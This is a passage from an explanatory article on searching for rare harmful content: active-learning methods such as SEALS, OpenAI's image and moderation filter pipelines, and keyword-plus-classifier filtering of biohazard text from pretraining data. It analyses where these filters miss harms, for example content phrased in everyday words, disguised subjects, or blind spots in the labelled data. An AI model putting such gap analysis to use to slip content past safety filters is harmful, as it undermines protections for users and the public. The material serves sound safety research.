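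Restricting the search to neighbours therefore caused little of the shortfall. On ImageNet, SEALS missed 25.8% of the images, and the full scan, which scored every image, missed 25.5%. Coleman and colleagues do not report whether the two methods missed the same images, but both did well and badly on the same classes. The correlation between their average precisions across classes was at least 0.9998 on ImageNet and about 0.99 on OpenImages.

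The 35% on OpenImages partly reflects how the test was set up. "Cattle" has 5,995 images, so 2,000 labels could cover at most a third of them. People had also checked only some of the labels. The experiment treated any image without a positive label as not showing the class, so finding an unlabelled photograph of a cow did not count.

SEALS performed close to the full scan with 20 or 50 positive seeds, with smaller and larger embedding networks, and with embeddings of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. It also worked when a network that needed less compute supplied the embeddings for the neighbour search. The gap between SEALS and the full scan was slightly wider with a network trained on unlabelled images. On OpenImages with uncertainty sampling, SEALS had lowered the mean average precision from 0.399 to 0.386, and increasing k to 1,000 raised it to 0.395.

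The full scan starts from the same seeds as the neighbour search and uses the same kind of classifier on the same embeddings. If these don't capture some kind of harm, both searches miss it and comparing them shows no difference. The experiments show that searching only neighbours can substitute for a full scan with less computation, but they don't show that either search finds every kind of item in a class.

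### The theorem and the diversity of the seeds

Coleman and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of SEALS. It assumes that a flat boundary through the origin of the embedding space separates the class from everything else. It also assumes that the search can ask for a label at any point in the space, and that all points within a distance δ of each other are neighbours. The number of labels needed then grows no faster than

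d × (γ ÷ δ + log(d × δ ÷ (ε × min(σ, 1))))

Here d is the number of dimensions in an embedding, γ is the largest distance from a seed to the region spanned by seeds with the opposite label, ε is the error the team will accept in the boundary's direction, and σ measures how diverse the seeds are.

The two terms inside the outer brackets correspond to two phases of the search. The search first moves from each seed towards the boundary in steps of length δ, so a distant seed needs many steps. Once it is close, each additional label halves the remaining distance.

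Diversity matters because each seed leads to one point near the boundary, and the search needs all these points to determine how the boundary tilts. In three dimensions, two points fix a flat surface through the origin unless both lie on the same line through the origin, in which case the surface can still rotate around that line. Seeds that are too alike cause the same problem in higher dimensions. They lead to boundary points in almost the same direction, so σ is close to zero and the bound becomes large. The theorem gives no guarantee at σ = 0, but moderately similar seeds add few labels because σ is inside a logarithm.

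The theorem is weaker evidence about real searches than it may seem. It requires at least d − 1 seeds, which is 255 for the 256-dimensional embeddings used on ImageNet, but the standard run started with 100. It also assumes that the search can query any point between two others, whereas a real collection may contain nothing between one group of harmful items and the next.

### Tight and scattered classes

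Coleman and colleagues built a neighbour graph for each class to see where real classes have gaps. They linked two images of the class if one was among the other's nearest neighbours. A connected component is a group of images that are all joined to one another by chains of links. The share of a class in its largest component indicates how much of the class a search that starts there can reach, and the average number of links between two images indicates how long that takes.

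On ImageNet, the largest component held most of the images for most classes. OpenImages classes were more fragmented, and results varied widely. In this table, recall comes from the highest-probability rule and average precision from uncertainty sampling. The last column gives results for a classifier trained on every label in the pool.

| Class | Largest component | Recall with SEALS | Average precision with SEALS | Average precision with all labels |
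|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 93% | 83.9% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Monster truck | 84% | 68.1% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Meal | 60% | 8.5% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Performing arts | 29% | 2.3% | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Electric blue | 19% | 11.5% | 0.00 | 0.06 |

"Electric blue" and "performing arts" both did badly, but apparently for different reasons. Even when trained on every label, the classifier for "electric blue" scored only 0.06, so the embedding barely captures the colour and a better search would not have helped much. For "performing arts", the embedding was good enough for a score of 0.53, but the search found only about 24 of the 1,030 images, including the five seeds. A full scan found about 26, so the problem was not the restriction to neighbours but that a classifier that had seen five examples could not recognise most of the others.

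A large component does not guarantee high recall either. "Stadium" had 77% of its images in one component, but SEALS recalled only 10.8% of them. Its images were almost six links apart on average, compared with fewer than three for "monster truck".

For 37 of the 153 OpenImages classes, active learning with SEALS and uncertainty sampling gave a lower average precision than labelling random images. For "cycling", the scores were 0.13 and 0.53. Active learning that scanned every image reached only 0.28, so most of the drop came from active learning rather than SEALS. The incomplete labels may be a cause, because a search for images like the seeds will find unlabelled bicycles, and the classifier then learns that these are not examples of cycling.

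The only text dataset in these experiments was 14 million sentences from Goodreads book reviews, in which the target was plot spoilers. Spoilers have little in common on the surface because each is about its own book. The average cosine similarity between two spoilers was 0.004, compared with 0.453 between images of the same class on ImageNet. SEALS again matched the full scan at finding positives, and about two fifths of the sentences it selected were spoilers, compared with 3.2% of the pool. But after 2,000 labels its classifiers were no better than those trained on random sentences, and with larger budgets they were worse. The spoilers were well linked, with 96.7% in one connected component at k = 100, so the problem was how widely they were spread.

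Requests for harmful help may resemble spoilers more than monster trucks, since they share a purpose but can be about almost anything. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that the ImageNet figures apply to text.

### Spreading the labels over the whole pool

A team worried about isolated groups could spread its labels across the whole pool. The k-centers method, also called Core-Set, repeatedly picks the item farthest from everything already labelled or picked. Coleman and colleagues found that it never beat random sampling. It doesn't use the classifier's predictions and spreads its picks across the whole pool, of which a rare class is only a very small part.

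In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) measured coverage directly by dividing the images of each class into 32 clusters and counting the share of clusters in which a search had found at least one image. In classes with fewer than 32 images, each image was its own cluster. Starting from one positive and five negative examples, they labelled 250 images for each class in a version of the CIFAR-100 image collection with very unequal class sizes. Core-Set reached 8.7% of the clusters, random sampling 11.1% and uncertainty sampling 89.9%.

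They also tested discriminative active learning, which selects the items least like those already labelled, but it reached only 9.6%. This is surprising because it was the best method for finding hate against the omitted religious groups in Silcock and Löwe's study. There it selected an average of 101 hateful comments, 94 of them aimed at groups missing from the seeds. Core-Set did no better than random sampling on that task, but on news articles it found 90% of the omitted sports stories, while random sampling found 56%.

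The results may differ because the two experiments measured "unlike" differently. Zaher and colleagues used fixed, general-purpose embeddings, in which most of the variation has nothing to do with the class. Silcock and Löwe used the internal representations of a classifier that they retrained in every round, so distances could reflect the task. They also had 50 positive seeds and 1,000 further labels. But they say their experiments do not explain why discriminative active learning succeeded on hate speech when Core-Set failed. A safety team therefore cannot assume that either method will find the kinds of examples missing from its seeds.

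### Collecting many examples of the same thing

The highest-probability rule tends to collect near-copies, so its results can lack variety even when recall is high. It gave the best recall on ImageNet but produced poor classifiers on the 10 billion images, probably because that pool contained so many near-duplicates. Zaher and colleagues saw the same tendency when searching for a bird species. The rule returned only correct images, but each showed the bird in the centre against almost the same background.

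Their alternative starts with the least certain of the images that the classifier labels positive. This raised coverage from 87.7% under the highest-probability rule to 95.4% on the CIFAR-100 data, and from 62.8% to 68.4% on a collection of plant photographs. These figures are encouraging, since even the simpler rule reached most clusters from a single positive example. However, the clusters describe visual variety within an object class. If the clustering does not separate one kind of harm from the others, a search could miss that kind without lowering the measured coverage.

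*SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) selects a batch of images that resemble a small set of rare examples, called seeds, without all resembling one another. It reports gains of up to 18% over earlier active-learning methods on rare classes. In one version, the batch's score includes each seed's similarity to the closest selected image. A batch scores well if it contains something near each seed, which prevents one common type from filling the batch. An image unlike all the seeds adds little to the score, so the method favors variety only within the range the seeds cover.

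### Where the seeds come from

In the ImageNet and OpenImages experiments, the five positive seeds came from the labelled class itself, so they could come from any part of it. If one kind of image makes up 10% of a class, the chance that at least one of five random members is of that kind is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

With 20 seeds the chance is 88%. A safety team draws its seeds from harms it already knows, so the chance is zero for a kind of harm that nobody on the team has seen, however many seeds they use.

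Coleman and colleagues did not test seeds from only one part of a class. Silcock and Löwe did, with seeds that covered only hate against Muslims, but their strategies could select from the whole pool. Limiting the candidates to neighbours, as SEALS does, would probably make the problem worse. Discriminative active learning worked by choosing comments unlike the labelled ones, and SEALS leaves such items out. SEALS does consider neighbours of the negative examples, so it can reach somewhat beyond the known harms, but the highest-probability rule will seldom pick those neighbours.

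Active learning tends to stay near the rare items it started with, which Lesci and Vlachos call path dependence in *AnchorAL* (2024). They add that this is worse when the rare items are scattered.

Rostami and Goodwin (2026), in *FunnelAL*, gave each search a harder start, with one positive and one negative example. They searched 2.15 million nature photographs for 20 species, each appearing in about 0.01% of them. SEALS found 80.6% of the target photographs within 600 labels with the highest-probability rule and 29.5% with uncertainty sampling, while random sampling found 0.5%. Results were weaker where classes overlap in the embedding. On satellite images of buildings and other sites, SEALS with the highest-probability rule found 45.1%.

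Rostami and Goodwin's own system, which also starts from the neighbours of the seed, did about as well on the species, but in 3 of 100 runs it never found a second example. In those runs, none of the seed's 511 nearest neighbours showed the same species, and after labelling them all the system fell back on random images. They point out that a real annotator could then add another seed. They also took every seed from the collection being searched, and warn that a seed from elsewhere may not be close to the collection's images of the same thing. For example, a photograph taken from the ground may look nothing like a satellite image of the same object.

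A written description can replace the missing example. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) used a network that gives texts and images comparable embeddings. A user who wants a classifier for "gourmet tuna" writes phrases such as "seared tuna" and "tuna sushi", and can add phrases for what does not count, such as "canned tuna". The system retrieves the 100 images nearest to each phrase, the user rates a random 100 of the retrieved images, and the process continues with active learning over a pool of 10 million. Within five minutes, the users' classifiers outperformed ones that relied on the description alone.

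A safety team could use this method to look for a harm it can imagine but has never seen in its data. Stretcu and colleagues caution that a single description or example is unlikely to capture all the variation in a subjective concept, so they follow the first search with active learning. The safety team would still need to think of a phrase for each kind of harm, and the embedding would have to place that phrase near real examples.

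## OpenAI's filters for violent, sexual and hateful content

In most of the SEALS experiments, the researchers already had labels for the pool, so they could count what a search had missed. A company that filters its own data has no such labels. In 2022 OpenAI described two filters it had built under these conditions, one for images and one for text. Both are now old, but OpenAI still uses much the same methods to build its general moderation model.

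### The image filter for DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, an image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To keep it from learning to produce graphic violence and sexual content, OpenAI first removed such images from the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, an OpenAI post from June 2022, explains how the team trained the classifiers used to filter the images. For each category, the team wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then used active learning to choose more images for people to label, in one step to reduce false positives and in another to reduce false negatives.

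The first step reduced false alarms. The team set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly all the known harmful images, and annotators labelled what it flagged. Most of these images were harmless, and retraining on them taught the classifier not to flag similar ones. The step also spared annotators from seeing many disturbing images. But the step could not find harmful images that the classifier missed, as OpenAI points out, because annotators saw only flagged images.

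### Searching from the classifier's own errors

The second step looked for those missed images:

1. Split the labelled images into parts, train a classifier on all parts but one, and test it on the part left out. Repeat this with different splits. OpenAI trained hundreds of classifiers in this way.
2. Pick out the harmful images that these classifiers tended to label harmless.
3. Search the unlabelled collection for the nearest neighbours of these images, using embeddings that capture visual similarity.
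4. Have people label the neighbours.

The team has to test the classifiers on images left out of training, because a classifier usually gets its own training images right. Suppose the labelled set contains 200 pictures of people fighting and two of cruelty to animals. If one fight picture is left out, the classifier can still learn from the other 199 and will probably recognise the missing one. With one cruelty picture left out, it has only a single example of cruelty to learn from and may well miss the one it hasn't seen. The errors therefore tend to reveal kinds of harm for which the team has few examples.

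This is why the method finds more useful training images than a search from typical examples. A typical fight picture's neighbours are mostly more fights, which the classifier already catches. Searching from a misclassified picture is likely to find some others that the classifier would also miss, so labelling the results improves it more.

Such a search can start from one known example, but it needs at least that one, because the test cannot reveal errors on a kind of image that is absent from the labelled set. The method also depends on harmful images looking alike. An image that is harmful only because of its context may have mostly harmless neighbours.

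The post does not give the number of extra harmful images the second step found or the recall of the finished filter. Its main evidence comes from two versions of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit or graphic images, the filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content. That is good evidence that the filter removed a lot of harmful material, but it is little evidence about rare kinds of harm that the requests may not have covered.

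### Harmless images that the filter removed

OpenAI set the final threshold to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it could add data later but would struggle to remove something a model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, or at least ten million images. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

These losses affected women more than men. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI compared the frequency of a few chosen words in the captions before and after filtering, and found that "woman" had fallen by 14% and "man" by 6%. It suggests that the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may be biased. If the classifiers were biased, they made a mistake like that of the Waseem classifier,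 which had learnt to treat football as a sign of abuse.

To correct the imbalance, the team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each remaining image a weight in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, so the image counts four times. The team kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learnt the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had thinned out.

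Reweighting largely worked. The drops of 14% and 6% shrank to changes of about 1%, one up and one down, and those for most other words shrank too. But the team could check only the words it had thought of. Reweighting also works only on the images that remain, so it cannot bring back a harmless kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

### Three ways of choosing text to label

The text filter is the classifier behind the Moderation API, a free service that OpenAI launched in 2022 for developers to screen text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built it. The classifier scores each text in eight categories. Five are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three cover severe cases (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence).

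Some of these categories hardly ever occur. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. The team repeatedly drew a large random sample of real traffic, scored it with the latest classifier, and chose texts for labelling through three parallel pipelines:

- The random pipeline ignored the scores.
- The high-scoring pipeline chose at random among texts that scored above a threshold in some category.
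- The uncertain pipeline chose texts with scores closest to 0.5.

The high-scoring and uncertain pipelines miss harmful texts that score near zero, as do the two selection rules that Rahman and colleagues compared. Of the three pipelines, only the random one can select such texts. It also keeps part of the training data representative of real traffic.

A small share of random texts in the mix will probably miss a blind spot in the classifier unless it is common. Suppose the classifier gives very low scores to a tenth of all self-harm prompts. These low-scoring prompts make up 0.004% of traffic, so people would have to label about 25,000 random texts to find one.

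The team then combined the three selections and grouped the texts by metadata (recorded facts about each text). It weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times larger than another got only ten times the weight. This makes the selection more varied, but only in ways that the metadata records.

Markov and colleagues tested the method by starting with 6,000 labelled public examples and running three rounds of selection. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from real traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. They ran the test once with the combined pipelines and once with random sampling alone.

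| Category | Random sampling | Combined pipelines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1× |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2× |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7× |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7× |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6× |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1× |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3× |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1× |

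The gains of 10 to 22 times make the method clearly worthwhile, but the figures for the rarest categories are rough. Three rounds of random sampling make about 6,000 labels, so a rate of 0.03% is only about two hateful threats. A third would have cut the gain from 22 times to about 13.

The classifier trained on the combined selection also improved more than the other one in every category. The researchers measured this on about 5,500 texts from real traffic, but they do not say how they chose the texts. If they chose at random, the test set probably contained only about five self-harm texts. If they used a classifier to find more, the test set may lack the harms that classifier misses.

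The table also does not show how varied the harmful texts were. A 20-fold gain in self-harm texts could be mostly texts of one familiar kind. The team did not try diversity sampling, which would have spread the labels over different kinds of text, because it lacked the computing power.

### Checking the labels

Markov and colleagues also audited their annotators. At first they compared annotators' labels with those of in-house auditors on random texts, but they learned little because almost all the texts were harmless. An annotator who marked everything harmless would be right about self-harm in more than 99.9% of random prompts.

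OpenAI's team audited 20 texts in each category. They chose ten that annotators had labelled harmful, to look for false alarms, and ten that the classifier gave a probability above 50%, to look for harms that annotators had overlooked and to estimate recall. The team found that this worked much better than random auditing when harm was rare.

But the recall estimate covers only harms that the classifier itself scores above 50%. If an annotator overlooks a veiled threat and the classifier gives it 3%, the text is in neither group, so the audit result would be the same with or without it. This is most likely to matter for implicit harm, which is hard for both people and classifiers to detect.

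A separate check did reach low-scoring texts. The team split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every text where the classifier disagreed with the label and audited a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled all the flagged texts. The error search for DALL·E 2 began in a similar way, but the image team used the disagreements as starting points for finding more harmful content, while the text team treated them as possible labelling mistakes. Because a disagreement can be either, a team should check the label before searching for similar examples.

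### Phrases mistaken for harm

Markov and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on unbalanced data may learn to flag anything of the form "X is hateful". An early version of their classifier labeled the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. It could also flag "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were harmful.

To find such phrases, the team removed words from training examples while the classifier's score stayed at 0.8 or above. This shortened the examples from an average of 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, judging by other companies' classifiers and lists of keywords, so the classifier was mostly reacting to the right words. The other 3% included stray punctuation and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised.

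In the test, a word or two was often enough for a high score, though this does not show that the classifier needed those words. If it relied on them heavily, the high-scoring pipeline would work partly like a keyword filter with a word list learnt from data. The classifier was also weak on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters, which keyword filters miss too.

OpenAI staff red-teamed the classifier before each release and found two more false associations. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples came from academic collections of tweets. It also gave high hate and violence scores to texts containing words such as "black", even when the word described a cat. The team tried to fix both problems by adding synthetic examples and changing the mix of sources.

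The fixes were only partial, and the published classifier could still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts containing "her". Only about 5% of its training data was in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. Markov and colleagues red-teamed each new version by hand, and they say this manual process could not be scaled up.

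### Synthetic examples for scarce categories

For some categories, several rounds of searching real traffic did not produce enough examples. The team filled these gaps with text written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and used this text in three ways.

At the start, the team had almost no examples of self-harm or graphic violence, so it generated some by filling in templates at random. One template was for a forum post about self-harm, written by a friend, that contained the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". Banning the obvious phrase is a simple way to get examples that a keyword filter would miss. Templates require no real examples, but somebody has to think of the situations that go into them.

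The team later showed GPT-3 real harmful examples from categories that stayed scarce and asked for more like them. People then labelled the results. Markov and colleagues report that this improved performance noticeably, but they give no figure. The new texts imitate known ones, so they probably add few kinds of harm that hadn't already been found.

The third use was to correct false associations. The team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which makes it harmless. Neither the insult nor the word "black" is then enough to predict the label.

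In another experiment, the researchers compared how much such templates and real data helped. They began with about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 synthetic ones and then added 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision, and range from 0 to 1.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With real traffic added too |
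|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |

Synthetic data clearly improved detection of hate, the main purpose of the templates. It helped little with self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. Adding real traffic to the training data then raised all four scores, self-harm most. The test texts also came from real traffic, which favours real training data, but the classifier has to handle real traffic in use.

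The team also used GPT-3 to generate twice as many synthetic texts as it had labelled examples, and labelled each one automatically according to what it had asked GPT-3 to write. Training on these texts made the classifier worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong. Synthetic examples therefore seem most useful for filling a specific gap or correcting a specific error, with people checking the results.

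### OpenAI's current moderation models

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) describes the current general model. OpenAI still combines real traffic, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic data, and refers readers to the paper by Markov and colleagues for details. OpenAI does not say in the document whether it has since added diversity sampling.

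OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model outperformed its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, with a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu. The model also extends coverage to images and adds two categories for instructions on how to commit wrongdoing. Selection can miss a whole type of harm if no category covers it. The 2022 classifier had no category for these instructions, so its pipelines for selecting high-scoring and uncertain examples did not target them.

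OpenAI released a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. This would be a large gain in precision, but the estimate does not show how many abusive images both tools miss.

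OpenAI also published the classifier's recall for children of different racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that it detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. A single overall recall figure would have hidden this gap. The cause is not known, but it could be too few or too similar training examples, or problems with the tags or test images. The training and test images came from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, so these figures may not apply to kinds of abuse image that nobody has reported.

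Another approach relies less on examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models, free for anyone to download, that read a written policy together with the text to be judged and reason about whether the policy applies. It explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from similarities between labelled examples. A written policy can cover a harm for which nobody has an example yet. OpenAI says the approach does especially well on new harms and where there are too few samples to train a good classifier.

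The published tests do not measure that advantage directly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on the public test set released with the 2022 classifier, and 79.8% for GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model. On a harder internal test, which required correct judgments of each text under several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Neither test separates familiar harms from unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

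Having a model read a policy for every message is also slow and expensive. OpenAI uses such a model, Safety Reasoner, internally for its own products, but in areas such as biology and self-harm a small, fast classifier first selects the texts that Safety Reasoner reviews. Any text the classifier misses goes unreviewed. This risk is smaller because the classifier only has to identify the subject, which is easier than assessing harm, and because OpenAI tunes it for high recall. Silcock and Löwe's news experiment also suggests that classifiers can learn some topics well even from biased seeds. But people trying to avoid detection can disguise the subject as well as the harm.

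## Keyword filtering of dangerous biology from pretraining data

Some developers search for harmful text to remove it from the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of documents. OpenAI did the same with images for DALL·E 2. If a pretraining filter misses a harmful document, the model learns from it, whereas a miss in a search for training examples leaves a classifier with one fewer example.

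The most detailed public account of this filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining easily undoes a model's tendency to refuse, but this matters less if the model was never trained on dangerous biology and so lacks the knowledge to reveal. They measured weapons knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. The test comes with 24,453 papers on the tested subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

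### A word list and a classifier

The full filter works as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, reads 15,231 of the papers on the tested subjects and lists technical terms that ordinary text is unlikely to contain.
2. The same model checks whether each term, on its own, is relevant to biological risk.
3. The team keeps a term only if papers on the tested subjects account for at least 40% of its occurrences. This left 6,178 terms, the blocklist.
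4. A document with two or more of these terms goes to a classifier. Every other document stays in the training data without review.
5. The team removes the documents that the classifier scores above a threshold.

The blocklist let through 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 375 million. It let through 90.64% of the documents for annealing, a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. Looking up words takes so little computation that the whole filter added less than 1% to the total.

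O'Brien and colleagues state the threshold in two ways. In one sentence, they pass documents that "do not contain more than two" listed terms, which would include a document with exactly two. Everywhere else, they escalate documents with two or more, the threshold also given in *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the project. "Two or more" is almost certainly right, although O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) kept both wordings in the conference version of the paper.

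The team trained the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. The labelled papers were nearly all scientific articles, so the team had a Llama model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and popular articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. They set a low threshold for removal, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

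### The documents behind the 98% recall

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist alone, without the classifier, had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3% on labelled papers and their rewrites. When they included the web documents, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%.

The blocklist's recall of 98% was measured on test documents, few of which it could have missed. The papers came from the same collection that supplied its terms. Three quarters of the relevant ones were rewrites by Llama, which was instructed to keep all technical terminology in lectures and articles. The blocklist had already flagged the web documents, so it could not miss any of them. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the blocklist catches web pages that explain the same subjects in everyday words.

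The web documents give a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on real text. Llama labeled about 8,500 of the 75,000 as relevant, or 11%, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases as relevant. If that sample is typical, the blocklist flagged about 3.9 million relevant pretraining documents and more than 30 million irrelevant ones.

Nobody knows how many relevant documents the blocklist missed. If one in 1,000 of the 375 million documents it passed was relevant, 375,000 relevant documents stayed in the training data and the true recall was about 91%. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters on the training data because labelling enough of it would be very difficult. Running the classifier on a random sample of the passed documents would be an easy first check, but the classifier was trained on many of the same papers used to build the blocklist, so it may miss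 the same documents.

### Four versions of the filter

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The models differed only in their training data. The team filtered the data for some models with the blocklist alone, which removes every flagged document, and for others with both the blocklist and the classifier.

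The table gives two scores on WMDP-Bio. For the multiple-choice score, the team left out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. For the cloze score, the model rates each of the four options as a continuation of the question, without being shown the others. Guessing gives 25% on both. MMLU is a general exam, and the last column averages its score with those from three tests of language and common sense.

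| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

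Every filter brought the cloze score down to about chance with little loss of general ability. The four filters' scores on WMDP-Bio differ by no more than random variation would produce with about 1,000 questions. Adding the classifier therefore did not visibly weaken the filtering, although it cut the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The higher general averages should be read with some caution. In the version that used the classifier only during annealing, the team replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The scores therefore reflect the added documents as well as the removed ones. Most of that version's gain also comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

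On multiple choice, all the filtered models scored well above the 25% expected from random guessing. They may have kept some knowledge or been good at guessing, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop from 43%, because a filtered and an unfiltered model both gained about two points when the team trained them on about 99,000 other multiple-choice items.

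O'Brien and colleagues infer from the near-chance scores that the filters' recall was high enough. This inference is reasonable for the subjects tested. But the questions come from the same collection of papers as the blocklist and much of the classifier's training data, so the test would not reveal a dangerous subject missing from that collection.

### The cost of false alarms

The documents removed after both filtering stages include an article on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a question about protecting program code, and a set of sentences for translation into French, one of them about drought monitoring. The classifier had trained only on English text. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters probably have a high false-positive rate.

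The blocklist could discard nearly a tenth of the data with little effect, so EleutherAI came to see under-filtering as the more common problem. That may not hold when text is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied filters for text quality, found that using no filter can be best for a language model in that case.

A filter can keep more useful text by removing parts of documents instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by trying to remove a model's medical ability while keeping its ability in the neighbouring subject of biology. Their classifier judges each token from the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the model's biology ability less than removing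 documents did.

Token removal also had a much stronger effect than document filtering. After document filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. After token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the fact that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise unrelated documents, which a document filter can catch only by discarding a lot of harmless text.

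### Anthropic's comparison of selection methods

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their methods included:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules in its prompt
- a comparison of two models, which flags a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
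- a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words
- a list of names associated with these weapons, which scores a document by how densely they occur.

They had no labelled documents, so they tested the methods on text that Claude had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small model reached 0.94. They did not score the name list this way, because they had designed it to catch only some of the harmful text.

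Running Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues ran the small model on every document. They then trained new models on data filtered in three ways. Adding the name list to the small model brought no consistent improvement. Adding Sonnet as a second step gave worse results, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. A good score on convenient test documents, such as the blocklist's 98%, is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work in training.

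With the small model alone, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin above guessing. The Deep Ignorance filters removed between 35% and 50% of the margin above guessing on multiple-choice questions. The models and questions differed too much to show which filter is better.

The name-list result suggests that a list adds little once a classifier has been run on every document. It does not show how much a classifier would find in the documents a list lets through, which we would need to know to assess the filtering in Deep Ignorance.

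Other developers publish less about their filtering. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

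### Learning from documents without listed terms

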